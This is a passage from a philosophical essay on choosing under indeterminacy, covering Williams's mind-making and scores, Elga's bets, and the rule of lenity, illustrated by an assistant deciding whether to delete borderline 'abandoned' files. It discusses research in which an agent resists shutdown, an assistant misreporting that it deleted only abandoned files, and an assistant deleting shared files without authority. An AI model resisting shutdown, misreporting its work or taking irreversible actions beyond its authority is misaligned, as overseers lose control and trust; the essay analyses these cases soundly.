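On the cautious reading of Williams's model, investing doesn't change what Alpha should believe about Omega. He still has the set of credences {0, 1} in "I am Omega", and he merely records which sharpenings fit what he has done, so that later acts don't undo it. Williams is more attracted to another reading, which he calls mind-making, on which Alpha makes a judgement when he acts. By investing, Alpha comes to believe that he is Omega, although he knows that the judgement was arbitrary and unsupported.

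Williams suggests that we can even treat the new belief as a response to evidence. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Alpha assumes that he acts rationally.
2. On the sharpenings where he is not Omega, it is irrational to invest.
3. He observes that he has invested.
4. So he rules out those sharpenings, and his set of credences in "I am Omega" shrinks from {0, 1} to {1}.

This assumes that if it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate what he ought to believe and do. According to every member of his set, a particular act is then required and he is not indifferent between rational acts, so he can infer from his own act which members to discard.

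It also explains why tossing a coin differs from choosing arbitrarily. Alpha can toss a coin without favouring either sharpening, so he can't infer from the toss which one to rule out, and he remains as undecided as before. If he instead chooses arbitrarily to invest, he makes up his mind, and his later choices have to be consistent with that decision.

But the evidence is very odd. If Alpha had rejected the offer, he would have concluded with equal confidence that he wasn't Omega. He knows this before he chooses, and he knows that his choice is random. Normally, the result of a random process is no evidence about an independent matter. Williams would reply that the choice is evidence because Alpha is assumed to be rational, and on each sharpening a rational Alpha makes one particular choice. Yet Alpha also knows that his chance of making the other choice was 0.5. Williams recognizes that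 the credences in Alpha's set don't match the chances he knows about, and compares this to having inside information about how a chancy process will turn out. But inside information ordinarily comes from somewhere other than the assumption that one will get things right.

Mind-making also requires Alpha to be certain that he is Omega while knowing that this is indeterminate. That conflicts with the Certainty premise in Santorio and Williams's proof, according to which a rational person who is certain of a claim is certain that it is determinate. On the cautious reading, the choice creates no new conflict, because Alpha's attitude stays the same.

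The stronger reading is more plausible when the chooser has the authority to settle the question. When a judge rules that a vehicle counts as a "lorry", the ruling can help to fix what the law is, so the judge isn't merely acting as if the vehicle were one. Similarly, the owner of the folder could decide that 11 months is long enough. The assistant has no such authority. If it arbitrarily deletes the design files and so comes to believe that they were abandoned, it may tell the owner that it deleted only abandoned files. On the cautious reading, it can tell her that the files were a borderline case and that it chose to delete them anyway.

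## Keeping a series of borderline choices consistent

Arbitrary choices are harder to defend when one leads to another. Suppose Alpha has accepted the broker's first offer and paid for the investment that will make Omega rich. Before Alpha enters the Cabinet, the broker returns and offers him half his money back if he cancels the contract. The refund would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5, but Omega would get nothing.

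| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest, then keep the contract | +100 | −100 |
| Invest, then cancel | +5 | −95 |
| Reject the first offer | +10 | −90 |

Once Alpha has invested, cancelling is better on the sharpenings where he isn't Omega than keeping the contract. Caprice therefore allows him to cancel, just as it allowed him to invest. But if he does both, he ends up 5 points worse off on every sharpening than if he had rejected the first offer. If the sharpenings are evenly split and Alpha randomizes separately each time, he invests half the time and cancels half of those investments, so he takes this loss in a quarter of cases.

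Williams finds this awkward but not contradictory. Two acts can each be permissible but impermissible together, as when someone may date either of two people but not both. Alpha's case is awkward because he knows about his first choice when he makes the second. Cancelling seems permissible as a response to the new offer but impermissible as the second half of a losing plan.

### Judging whole sequences

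The simplest repair is to apply Caprice to whole courses of action, as Weatherson does. A course is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Investing and keeping the contract is best if Alpha is Omega, and rejecting the first offer is best if he isn't. Investing and then cancelling is best on neither sharpening, so it is impermissible. Alpha can also apply Randomize to whole courses by picking one sharpening at random at the start and acting on it throughout.

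But Alpha may not know that the broker will return, and no one can plan for every offer that might come. Williams calls an imaginary agent who could do this a hyperplanner. He thinks telling an ordinary person to adopt such a plan is like telling them to hit a bullseye from twenty metres. A wise adviser couldn't just tell Alpha the first step of a good plan either, because investing starts a good plan if he keeps the contract but a terrible one if he later cancels.

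### Keeping a score

Williams therefore wants a rule that Alpha can follow one choice at a time. He borrows from Stewart Shapiro the idea of a score, here a record of the sharpenings not yet ruled out. It starts with all of them. Whenever Alpha does something that is permissible on only some of the remaining sharpenings, he removes the others. Each later act must be best on at least one that is left. If Alpha invests, he removes the sharpenings on which he isn't Omega, and he may no longer cancel.

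The score also gives Alpha a practical reason to choose at random himself instead of tossing a coin. Tossing a coin doesn't commit him to a view on whether he is Omega, so it removes no sharpenings. If he invests because of a toss, the score still allows him to cancel at a loss when the broker comes back.

To use Randomize with a score, Alpha has to update the chances. Williams illustrates this with two successive decisions, first whether to do A and then whether to do B, where doing both would guarantee a loss. The table gives the share of sharpenings on which each combination is best.

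| | Do B | Don't do B |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 0 | 0.3 |
| Don't do A | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It does A with a chance of 0.3.
2. If it does A, the only sharpenings left are those that favour A without B, so its chance of doing B is now 0.
3. If it doesn't do A, shares of 0.2 and 0.5 remain, which add up to 0.7. It now does B with a chance of 0.2/0.7 = 2/7, and otherwise, with a chance of 5/7, does neither.

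The overall chance of doing only B is 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2, and of doing neither is 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. These match the original shares, so deciding step by step gives the same chances as picking one sharpening at the start. If the agent had randomized separately for A and B, with chances of 0.3 and 0.2, it would have done both 6 per cent of the time.

Williams tests the updated rule on the forced-march sorites, in which a speaker has to classify a long row of colour patches, one after another, as red or not red. Suppose there are 99 borderline patches and 100 places where the boundary could be, all with equal weight. The speaker calls the first patch red with a chance of 99/100, the second with a chance of 98/99 and so on. She has only a 10 per cent chance of calling the first 90 patches red, but if she does, her chance of calling the 91st red is still 9/10, although it looks rather orange. If she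 had seen that patch on its own, the chance would have been only 9/100. The model therefore explains why people feel so much pressure to repeat their last verdict.

The model doesn't explain everything people do. Someone who finally calls a patch not red will often, when asked about the last few patches, call them not red too. A speaker who kept the score wouldn't do this, because she would already have removed the sharpenings on which those patches are not red. Williams acknowledges the problem and suggests that one could elaborate the model.

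Williams also assumes that a finite series of choiceworthy acts should itself be choiceworthy. He reports that Teddy Seidenfeld showed that one controversial principle for choosing under uncertainty forces a rational agent onto a dominated path. Anyone who accepts that principle could therefore reject the assumption, and with it the main reason for keeping a score.

### Two bets on one claim

The same problem arises when we represent thin evidence with a set of credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to have an exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, and many philosophers would recommend a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person must still have a single credence.

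His argument uses two bets on a claim H. You know that you will be offered both, one right after the other, and that your opinion about H won't change in between.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Rejecting both bets is irrational, because accepting both guarantees you $5. With a single credence p in H, you would accept Bet A if p is below 0.6 and Bet B if p is above 0.4, so you would always accept at least one. But if your credences range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is worth taking at some of them and not at others. Caprice and similar rules therefore let you reject Bet A and then Bet B.

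A rule could avoid this by fixing exact odds, such as always betting as if your credence were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If it was odd to demand an exact credence that the next object is toothpaste, it is just as odd to demand that you pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it is.

The alternative is to link the two choices, and Elga considers three ways to do that:

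- **Narrow.** Acting narrows your credences. When you reject Bet A, your range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, so you will accept Bet B. Elga objects that you would be changing your opinion without any relevant evidence. Someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, and confident of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.
- **Plan.** Your credences stay the same, but when you reject Bet A you form a plan to accept Bet B, and you must follow it. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has rejected Bet A and is now deciding about Bet B. In another, Bet B is the only bet on offer. Accepting or rejecting Bet B would have exactly the same consequences for her in both, so rationality can't require her to accept it in only one of them. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, Elga thinks a rule against breaking them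 is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.
- **Sequence.** Each rejection is rational, but the pair isn't. Elga objects that Sally could then reject Bet B and stay perfectly rational in only one of the two situations, though they are alike in everything she cares about.

Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, hold that a rational person sometimes has to follow a plan even when it no longer serves her desires. They point out that people who keep their plans can satisfy their desires better than people who don't. Elga isn't persuaded, and cites Michael Bratman's objection that following such a plan is a kind of rule worship.

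Williams's score works like Narrow, so he has to answer the objection about evidence. He offers two replies. The first is that Alpha's beliefs never change. Alpha only updates a record that helps him avoid bad combinations, which doesn't require evidence. The second is to accept Narrow and, as on the mind-making view, treat Alpha's own act as the evidence.

The first reply brings back the problem with Sally, because the score is very similar to a plan. If Alpha cares only about his own welfare, why should a record of past choices constrain him when it makes no difference to his options now? Williams answers that keeping the record is a practical way to ensure that the whole course of action is permissible. This will persuade only someone who already thinks that whole courses of action matter.

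The second reply is better suited to indeterminacy than to uncertainty about the weather. If you put on a poncho and become certain of rain, you may turn out to be wrong, but no fact will ever contradict Alpha's belief that he is Omega. This removes one objection to the belief but provides no evidence for it.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness. On one way of developing this idea, Sally has a single credence on each sharpening, but it is indeterminate which credence she has. No single credence permits her to reject both bets, so rejecting both is determinately irrational. On each sharpening, her credence settles what she should do about Bet B whether or not she was offered Bet A, so the requirements of rationality are the same in both situations, as Elga demands. But when Sally is about to reject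 Bet B, it is indeterminate whether doing so would be a mistake, even though she knows that at least one of the two rejections must be.

Elga also concedes, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that someone following the worst-case rule can escape his argument by thinking ahead. She foresees that if she accepts Bet A she will also accept Bet B, because the pair guarantees $5, while Bet A alone might lose $10. If she rejects Bet A, she will reject Bet B too and gain nothing, so she accepts both. Elga agrees with Seidenfeld on this point, and with Sahlin and Weirich, who defend the rule along these lines in *Unsharp sharpness*. But he notes that the rule has other odd results, such as sometimes requiring a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

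The same foresight protects an Alpha who follows the worst-case rule. He can see that if he invests he will later cancel, because −95 is better than −100. Investing would give him +5 or −95, so he rejects the first offer. More generally, Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

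### Paying Alpha to wait

Elga also raised a problem for the score itself. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 point, to wait five minutes and then face the original choice again. Waiting looks obviously better, since Alpha keeps both options and gains some money, but the score forbids it if he knows that he will later choose at random with even chances. Waiting is then worth the same as tossing a coin for the same payment (+56 or −94) and, like the coin toss, is best on neither sharpening.

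If Alpha judges whole sequences instead, he ought to wait. If he is Omega, the best sequence is to wait and then invest (101), and if he isn't, it is to wait and then reject (−89). So the single-choice rule forbids waiting, which is the first step of every sequence that the sequence rule permits. Williams built the single-choice rule as a way to follow the sequence rule, and he accepts that it needs rethinking.

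Alpha could decide now to wait and then invest, but the broker could make the later offer depend on something unlikely, such as a vote of the United Nations, and nobody plans for every such possibility. Williams settles on two other answers he considers stable. One is to pair each sharpening with a complete plan and let Alpha take any next step that fits a plan not yet ruled out. All the plans start with waiting, so Alpha should wait. The drawback is that his reason for waiting no longer comes from weighing his present options in the usual way.

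Williams's other answer is mind-making. On the sharpenings where Alpha is Omega, investing is rational. Alpha assumes he will be rational, so he is certain there that he will invest after the delay. Waiting is therefore worth 101 on those sharpenings and, by the same reasoning, −89 on the others. Alpha gets the right answer, but only by again setting aside the known chances.

### Choosing afresh

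Much of this difficulty disappears if earlier choices never bind later ones. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) defends the view that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality, meaning norms that fundamentally govern how a person's attitudes or acts at different times fit together. She objects to Williams's theory and proposes replacing it with time-slice theories of action under indeterminacy. She argues mainly by analogy with ethics that we should understand people torn between interpretations of a situation in the same way as people torn between incommensurable values.

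The analogy makes the score look too restrictive. In the example of the two charities, the arts gift is better only at the highest of the three weights, 0.6. A donor who gives to the arts once and keeps a score would have to use that weight from then on, and so prefer the 20-unit arts gift to any gift of less than 30 units to the homeless. But most people think someone may support the arts this year and the homeless next year.

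Williams can point out that hard choices between values have constraints too. He cites Ruth Chang's work on how choices between options on a par must fit together. A donor who passes up a gift to the arts to give to the homeless, then swaps that for a smaller gift to the arts than the first, has made a mistake however one weighs the two causes.

A time-slice theorist must address people who accept such losses. The simplest time-slice theory applies Caprice to each choice separately, which allows Alpha to invest and then cancel. Thinking ahead does not reliably prevent this. If Alpha expects to cancel with probability c, investing is worth 100 − 95c on the sharpenings where he is Omega, which is more than the 10 he gets from rejecting unless c is above about 0.95. An Alpha who knows there is an even chance that he will cancel may still invest, and he will end up with the certain loss a quarter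 of the time.

She could reply that each choice was reasonable when Alpha made it, and that people often lose something by changing their minds. A student who buys a piano and sells it at a loss to take up painting hasn't necessarily been irrational. But the student usually doesn't foresee changing her mind, whereas Alpha can see the whole series in advance, which makes his loss much harder to excuse. So denying that past choices matter has a real drawback, although it may be a smaller one than the score's lifelong commitments.

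### Options already turned down

One compromise, from work on agents with incomplete preferences, forbids the losing sequences of choices and very little else. Such agents lack a preference between some options even after one of them is slightly improved. Some researchers want AI agents to have such preferences so that people can safely switch them off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Elliott Thornley studied agents that plan by working backwards from their last choice. Under his conditions, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will try to stop anyone pressing the shutdown button. His proposed solution relies on gaps in the agent's preferences.

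John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that these gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. For example, such an agent may swap a slightly improved A for B, then swap B for plain A, and end up worse off than it started. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems meant to refute the objection. The key idea is that an agent shouldn't take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the improved A, the agent may therefore keep B but may not swap it for plain A.

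This rule also stops Alpha from cancelling. He passed up the chance to reject the first offer, which would have left him with +10 or −90. Cancelling would leave him with +5 or −95, which is worse either way. To handle Elga's bets, the rule has to cover plans as well as single acts. Rejecting both bets leaves you with nothing. That is worse than the plan of accepting both, which you turned down, but it is not worse than accepting Bet A alone.

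The difference from the score appears if the broker offers Alpha a second, separate investment on the same terms, with a second party at stake. The values for this second offer follow from those for the first.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both investments | 200 | −100 |
| Accept one | 110 | −90 |
| Accept neither | 20 | −80 |

Accepting only one investment is best on neither sharpening, so an Alpha who keeps a score has to accept the second if he accepted the first. But neither alternative is better on every sharpening than accepting only one, so the new rule allows it. Under this rule, Alpha avoids certain losses without settling whether he is Omega.

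Elga's objection still applies, because the rule makes what Alpha may do depend on options that are no longer available. Critics also worry that turning down options can gradually restrict an agent's later choices, which they call "trammelling". A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that Petersen's approach doesn't avoid trammelling but "just frontloads" it, so that all the restriction happens at the start. That would matter for the shutdown proposal if an agent ended up behaving as though it had no gaps in its preferences.

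A score can have this effect. Suppose the assistant deletes a batch of files that has been idle for 11 months and later keeps a batch that has been idle for seven. Of the four sharpenings of "abandoned" (six, nine, 12 and 18 months), only nine months fits both choices. After two arbitrary decisions, the assistant is using an exact definition that the owner never gave it.

### The same request every month

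Suppose that each month the assistant faces a new batch of files that have been idle for 11 months, and it can't archive them. If it deletes the first batch, what should it do with the second?

| View | Later batches idle for 11 months |
|---|---|
| Caprice for whole sequences, or the score | Delete them all |
| Mind-making | Delete them all, and believe that they are abandoned |
| Never take an option worse than one already turned down | Delete or leave each one |
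| Caprice for each choice separately | Delete or leave each one |
| Expected value at a credence of 0.5 | Leave them all, including the first |

An assistant with a single fixed credence treats the batches alike without having to remember what it did before. This is an advantage only if the assistant has some justification for that credence.

The argument about certain losses doesn't give the assistant a reason to follow its first decision. Over a year, deleting all 12 batches is worth +120 if deletion is permitted and −360 if it is forbidden, and leaving them all is worth 0. Deleting six and leaving six is worth +60 or −180, so neither alternative is better than the mixture on every sharpening. The score forbids the mixture only because it isn't best on any sharpening, which is also why Caprice forbade archiving. Anyone who found that reason unconvincing for one batch should also find it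 unconvincing for 12.

Consistency also matters for fairness and predictability. If the batches belong to different teams, a team whose files the assistant deleted in March can fairly complain when it spares another team's files in April. Colleagues also need to know what to expect, and if the assistant randomized each choice separately with even chances, it would treat all 12 of a year's batches alike only once in 2,048 years on average. A time-slice theorist can accept these reasons, because the unfairness and the colleagues' expectations are among the facts the assistant faces in April. The fairness reason also answers Elga's point about Sally in this case, because deleting the first batch changes the situation for an assistant that cares about fairness.

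Following precedent also makes the first decision much more important. If the assistant randomizes once and applies the result to 1,000 batches, there is an even chance that it deletes everything, for +10,000 or −30,000. Randomizing separately for each batch would give about half of either figure. It is hard to accept that the first decision should settle the other 999 unless it was made for some reason other than chance.

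Even a perfectly kept score covers only one agent. Williams illustrated inconstancy by imagining duplicates of Alpha who choose differently, and each duplicate would keep his own score. If several copies of the assistant look after folders for the same company, one could delete every 11-month batch while another leaves them all. Both would be consistent by Williams's standard, but they would treat the same kind of files differently for different teams. To be fair to the teams, the copies would have to share a single score.

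## Fixing a default in advance, as criminal law does

An assistant that follows its own precedents will treat every 11-month batch alike, but only because of an arbitrary first decision. The folder's owner could avoid this by deciding in advance what should happen to borderline files. Criminal courts have had such a default for centuries. Under the rule of lenity, a judge who finds a criminal statute ambiguous reads it in the defendant's favour.

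### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the statute

Lenity deals only with doubt about what a statute means. If a court doubts what the defendant did, it applies the standard of proof, which is beyond a reasonable doubt. If a criminal law is so unclear that people can't tell what it forbids, American courts hold it void for vagueness.

| What is in doubt | In the folder | In a criminal court |
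|---|---|---|
| What happened | The log is missing (version U) | Acquit unless the proof is beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Whether the rule covers it | "Abandoned" is undefined (version I) | Rule of lenity |
| Whether the rule sets any usable standard | "Delete anything inappropriate" | Void for vagueness |

The standard of proof resembles the expected-value calculation for version U. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If p is the credence that the defendant is guilty, convicting has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and acquitting has an expected loss of p. Convicting is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but the assistant's threshold of 0.75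 for deleting files that it can't archive comes from the same kind of comparison.

Lenity has a different basis. In *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), the defendant was accused of manslaughter on an American ship on a river in China, but the statute covered killings on the "high seas". As Harawa recounts in *Reviving lenity* (2025), Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that the government's argument for including rivers had force. He refused to extend the statute because he thought it unsafe for a court to rely on probability when interpreting a penal law.

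### Receipts or profits

In *United States v. Santos* (2008), the Supreme Court had to decide what "proceeds" meant in the federal money-laundering statute. Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana and used some of the money from bets to pay his collectors and the winners. A jury convicted him of gambling offences and, because of these payments, of money laundering. He was sentenced to 60 months in prison for the gambling and 210 months for the laundering.

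Federal law forbids using the "proceeds" of certain crimes to promote those crimes, but Congress hadn't defined "proceeds". If the word means receipts, Santos laundered money whenever he paid a winner out of the bets. If it means profits, he didn't, because profits are what remains after expenses. Learning more about the payments wouldn't have settled which meaning was right.

Justice Antonin Scalia's argument for Santos ran as follows:

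1. An undefined word has its ordinary meaning. Dictionaries give both "receipts" and "profits", and any preference they show for "receipts" is slight.
2. The context doesn't help. Every provision of the statute that uses the word makes sense on either reading, and in other criminal laws Congress has sometimes defined "proceeds" as receipts and sometimes as profits.
3. So there is no more reason to choose one reading than the other, and the tie goes to the defendant.
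4. The "profits" reading is always better for defendants, so the Court should adopt it.

The government replied that Congress wanted to punish people who conceal or promote crime, and that profits are harder to prove than receipts. Scalia thought the first point begged the question, since Congress might equally have wanted to stop criminals from investing their gains in new crimes. He answered the second by saying that courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of defendants, not prosecutors. He also pointed out that almost every lottery pays its winners. On the "receipts" reading, almost every illegal lottery would also be money laundering, and organizers who faced at most five years in prison would face up to 20 more. Prosecutors could threaten the heavier charge to get a guilty plea to the lighter one.

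The Court split 4–1–4. Justices Souter and Ginsburg joined Scalia's opinion, and Justice Thomas joined all but one part. Justice Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kennedy and Breyer. He noted that 14 states, a model act and a treaty define "proceeds" to include receipts, though Scalia answered that most of these definitions came after the federal statute. Justice Stevens voted for Santos on narrower grounds. He thought that "proceeds" could mean profits for a gambling business and receipts for the sale of contraband, because the legislative history supported "receipts" only for contraband. Scalia objected that the same provision can't mean different things for different defendants. But Stevens's vote decided the case, so the Court's holding covered only cases in which no legislative history supports "receipts".

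Although "proceeds" is ambiguous rather than vague, its two readings work like two sharpenings of a vague word. Profits are part of receipts, so anyone who launders money on the "profits" reading also launders it on the "receipts" reading. By adopting "profits", Scalia limited punishment to conduct that is criminal on both readings. In a case like this, lenity lets a court punish only what is determinately a crime.

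In 2009 Congress amended the statute so that "proceeds" includes gross receipts. Scalia had argued that lenity should prompt such amendments, because it puts the burden of seeking a clearer law on the party best placed to get one from Congress. Similarly, a 1547 English law imposed a harsher penalty for stealing "Horses". The courts read the plural strictly and did not apply the penalty to anyone who had stolen only one, so Parliament passed a corrected law the following year.

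### How much ambiguity is enough?

*Santos* was an easy case for lenity if, as Scalia thought, the two readings were tied. Judges disagree about what to do when one reading is somewhat better. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court described lenity as a rule for a "grievous ambiguity". Some other cases require less ambiguity. The Congressional Research Service (2008) quotes one from 1917, under which a court can punish someone only if their case falls "plainly and unmistakably" within a statute.

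The disagreement became explicit in the Supreme Court's *Wooden v. United States* (2022). William Dale Wooden had burgled ten storage units in a single night by breaking through the walls between them. He was later caught with a gun he wasn't allowed to have. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, that offense carries a minimum sentence of 15 years for anyone with three previous convictions for certain crimes committed on different "occasions". The Justices agreed that Wooden's burglaries took place on one occasion, but Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh disagreed about lenity.

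Gorsuch thought that lenity should decide the case, because reasonable people could differ about what counts as one occasion. His example was someone who sells drugs to the same undercover officer twice, an hour apart, on the same street corner. In his view, any reasonable doubt about whether a penal law applies should favour the defendant. He traced the requirement that ambiguity be "grievous" to *Huddleston*, where the Court had found no ambiguity, so its remark about lenity did not affect the result.

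Kavanaugh thought judges should turn to lenity only after using every other tool of interpretation. By then they will usually have found a best reading, so lenity will rarely, if ever, matter. He also worried that a lower threshold would make outcomes less predictable, because ambiguity is "in the eye of the beholder". He would instead protect people who couldn't have known they were breaking the law by relying on the requirement that the government prove a guilty state of mind.

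Neither Justice uses numbers, but suppose a judge is 0.7 confident that the best reading of a statute covers what the defendant did. On Kavanaugh's approach, the judge adopts that reading and the defendant loses. On Gorsuch's, the 0.3 chance that the statute doesn't apply looks like a reasonable doubt, so the defendant wins. They also seem to disagree about how often a statute has a best reading. Kavanaugh thinks it nearly always does, while Gorsuch expects many cases that the statute doesn't settle, for which courts need a separate rule.

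Gorsuch also asked how a judge can impose a 15-year sentence without being sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the law applies to the facts, when a jury must be that sure of the facts themselves. In *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), the Court held that a jury must decide beyond a reasonable doubt whether a defendant's past crimes took place on different occasions. The Court didn't settle how clear the meaning of "occasion" has to be.

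His question is a strong one if the law has an answer that judges might get wrong. If the statute leaves the matter indeterminate, there is no answer to get wrong, so a high threshold can't be justified as a way to avoid mistakes. Lenity then needs a justification that doesn't depend on accuracy.

In June 2025, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Hewitt v. United States* that the First Step Act, a 2018 sentencing reform, applied to certain defendants awaiting resentencing after courts threw out their earlier sentences. *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* describes Justice Jackson's majority opinion as a turn toward Gorsuch's effort to get the Court to take lenity more seriously. But in December 2025, Harawa reported that the choice between "reasonable doubt" and "grievous ambiguity" was still unsettled and that every federal court of appeals had used both standards. In *Rutherford v. United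 States* (2026), the Court ruled against prisoners seeking early release. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* (2026), the Court found that the Sentencing Commission's more generous interpretation conflicted with the statute's text.

### Laws too vague to enforce

In *Santos* the Court could choose the milder of two dictionary definitions, but some laws have no manageable list of readings. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), a company building bridges for the state of Oklahoma challenged a law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the current daily wage in the "locality" of the work. The Supreme Court found that employers in any area paid a range of wages, so there was no single current rate, and that no one could say whether a "locality" was a village, a county or something larger. A contractor could know what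 every worker in Oklahoma earned and still not know how much to pay. The Court held that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at what it means.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned the Armed Career Criminal Act, as Wooden's case did. One clause counted a previous crime as violent if it involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Courts had to judge an imagined ordinary case of the crime rather than what the defendant had actually done. They had to estimate the risk in that ordinary case and decide whether it was serious enough. Scalia asked whether an ordinary case of witness tampering involves a bribe or a threat of violence. In four earlier cases on the clause, the Court had not found a test that worked for every crime. Six Justices held the clause void for vagueness.

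*Johnson* doesn't make every vague law invalid. Many statutes refer to a "substantial risk", and Scalia saw no general problem with asking a jury whether someone's actual conduct created one. He also rejected the idea that a law is valid as long as it has some clear cases. Courts had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices, although charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have broken it. Whether a vague law is valid therefore depends on how vague it is, not just on whether it has clear or borderline cases.

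The Supreme Court of Canada tolerates more vagueness. In *R. v. Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society* (1992), pharmacists and their associations, charged with conspiring to lessen competition "unduly", argued that the word was too vague. The court unanimously upheld the law. It held that a law is unconstitutionally vague only if it gives too little guidance for legal debate, so that courts can't determine its meaning by reasoning from legal criteria. The law doesn't have to make the result of a case predictable. "Abandoned" would probably pass this test, because colleagues could argue sensibly about how long the files had been idle, who had made them and whether the project was over, though they might still disagree.

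The US Supreme Court could have said more about vagueness in *United States v. Hemani* (2026), decided on 18 June, but it ruled for Ali Hemani under the Second Amendment instead. Federal law bars any "unlawful user" of a controlled substance from having a gun. Pepperdine Law published a commentary on whether that includes someone who tried a drug once, a weekend smoker, or only someone who is high while holding the gun. Hemani, who used marijuana about every other day, had first argued that the phrase was void for vagueness. The government had claimed that the ban covered anyone who regularly used any amount of a drug for anything but its prescribed purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026).

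### Whether to punish and whether to act

If the assistant applied lenity directly, it would read its instruction in its own favour and could delete the design files. Whether that makes sense depends on why courts have the rule.

One reason is notice. Gorsuch admits that few people read statutes, but he thinks the state should punish people only under rules it has announced in advance. This supports treating an assistant leniently if it deletes the design files, because nobody had told it they were off limits. Similarly, one could withhold penalties for borderline acts when training an AI system. But this argument gives the assistant no reason to delete the files, and the colleagues who use them had no notice that they might disappear.

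Lenity also protects the legislature's authority. A judge who stretches a criminal statute makes law in place of Congress, and an assistant that deletes borderline files sets the storage policy in place of the owner. Leaving every borderline file alone also sets a policy, just as choosing "profits" did in *Santos*, but the owner can easily reverse it by asking for the files to be deleted, whereas she can't undo a permanent deletion. Similarly, Congress could change the meaning of "proceeds" for future cases, but nobody could have given Santos back the years he had spent in prison.

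A further reason is that the state is much more powerful than the people it prosecutes. Gorsuch imagines a sheriff who takes your home under a loosely written statute, and a judge who tells you that the law was ambiguous but that the sheriff wins because the ambiguity wasn't grievous. The law in this example gives the sheriff authority to act, so resolving the doubt in the homeowner's favour means that the sheriff must not act. In *Santos*, the ambiguous law was a prohibition, and the defendant escaped punishment for something he had already done because the doubt was resolved in his favour.

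The assistant is more like the sheriff than like Santos, because it needs authority over files that other people use. The reasons for lenity therefore support restraint, although applying the words "read it in favour of the person who acted" literally would support deletion. Similarly, striking down a vague prohibition leaves people free to act, but an instruction too vague to apply gives the assistant no authority to delete anything.

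But lenity only helps a judge decide whether to punish an act, not whether anyone should do it. After *Santos*, paying a lottery winner from the bets was no longer money laundering, but it still helped to keep an illegal business running. A court choosing between two readings of a word also has no option like Archive, which gets most of the benefit of deletion at little risk. And when the disk is almost full, leaving the files hurts everybody, including the people the default was meant to protect.

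### Two instructions with opposite defaults

The owner can put a default into the instruction. A permissive instruction, such as "delete old files unless they are clearly not abandoned", is a version of "act unless clearly forbidden". A restrictive one, such as "delete files only if they are clearly abandoned", is a version of "act only if clearly permitted". Under either instruction, the assistant may delete files that nobody has opened for five years and must keep files that somebody edited this morning. But only the permissive instruction lets it delete the design files.

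The two instructions would be equivalent in ordinary logic without the word "clearly". Adding it makes them differ on every borderline act, because such an act is neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden.

Once the owner has chosen a default, the assistant no longer faces version I. Under the permissive instruction, deletion is permitted and is worth 10. Under the restrictive one, it is forbidden and would be worth −30. The assistant can comply perfectly with either instruction, so the owner has to choose between them by predicting which will give her better results.

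To do that, she can let the two columns of the payoff table stand for whether she would be content to lose a particular batch. This changes what the −30 represents, from the wrong of acting without permission to her regret at losing something that she wanted to keep. The question is now an ordinary uncertain one about her own preferences. The formulas for version U therefore apply, with the share of borderline batches that she would be content to lose in place of the credence. Over 100 borderline batches, the totals are:

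| Batches she would be content to lose | Permissive: delete them all | Restrictive: archive them all | Restrictive: leave them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −600 | 300 | 0 |
| 80 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| 95 | 800 | 650 | 0 |

The thresholds are also the same as in version U, so the permissive default is better only if the owner would be content to lose more than 90 of the 100 batches, or more than 75 if archiving is impossible. The restrictive default is therefore a good choice for deletion unless the owner is very rarely attached to old files, and it is even better when the files can be archived instead.

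The result changes when the disk is full. If archiving is impossible and leaving a batch loses 40 points whatever she would have preferred, the restrictive default loses 4,000 points over 100 batches. The permissive default loses at most 3,000, even if she wanted to keep every batch. A drafter who adopts a restrictive default therefore needs either an exception for cases where doing nothing does serious harm or a way for the assistant to ask her.

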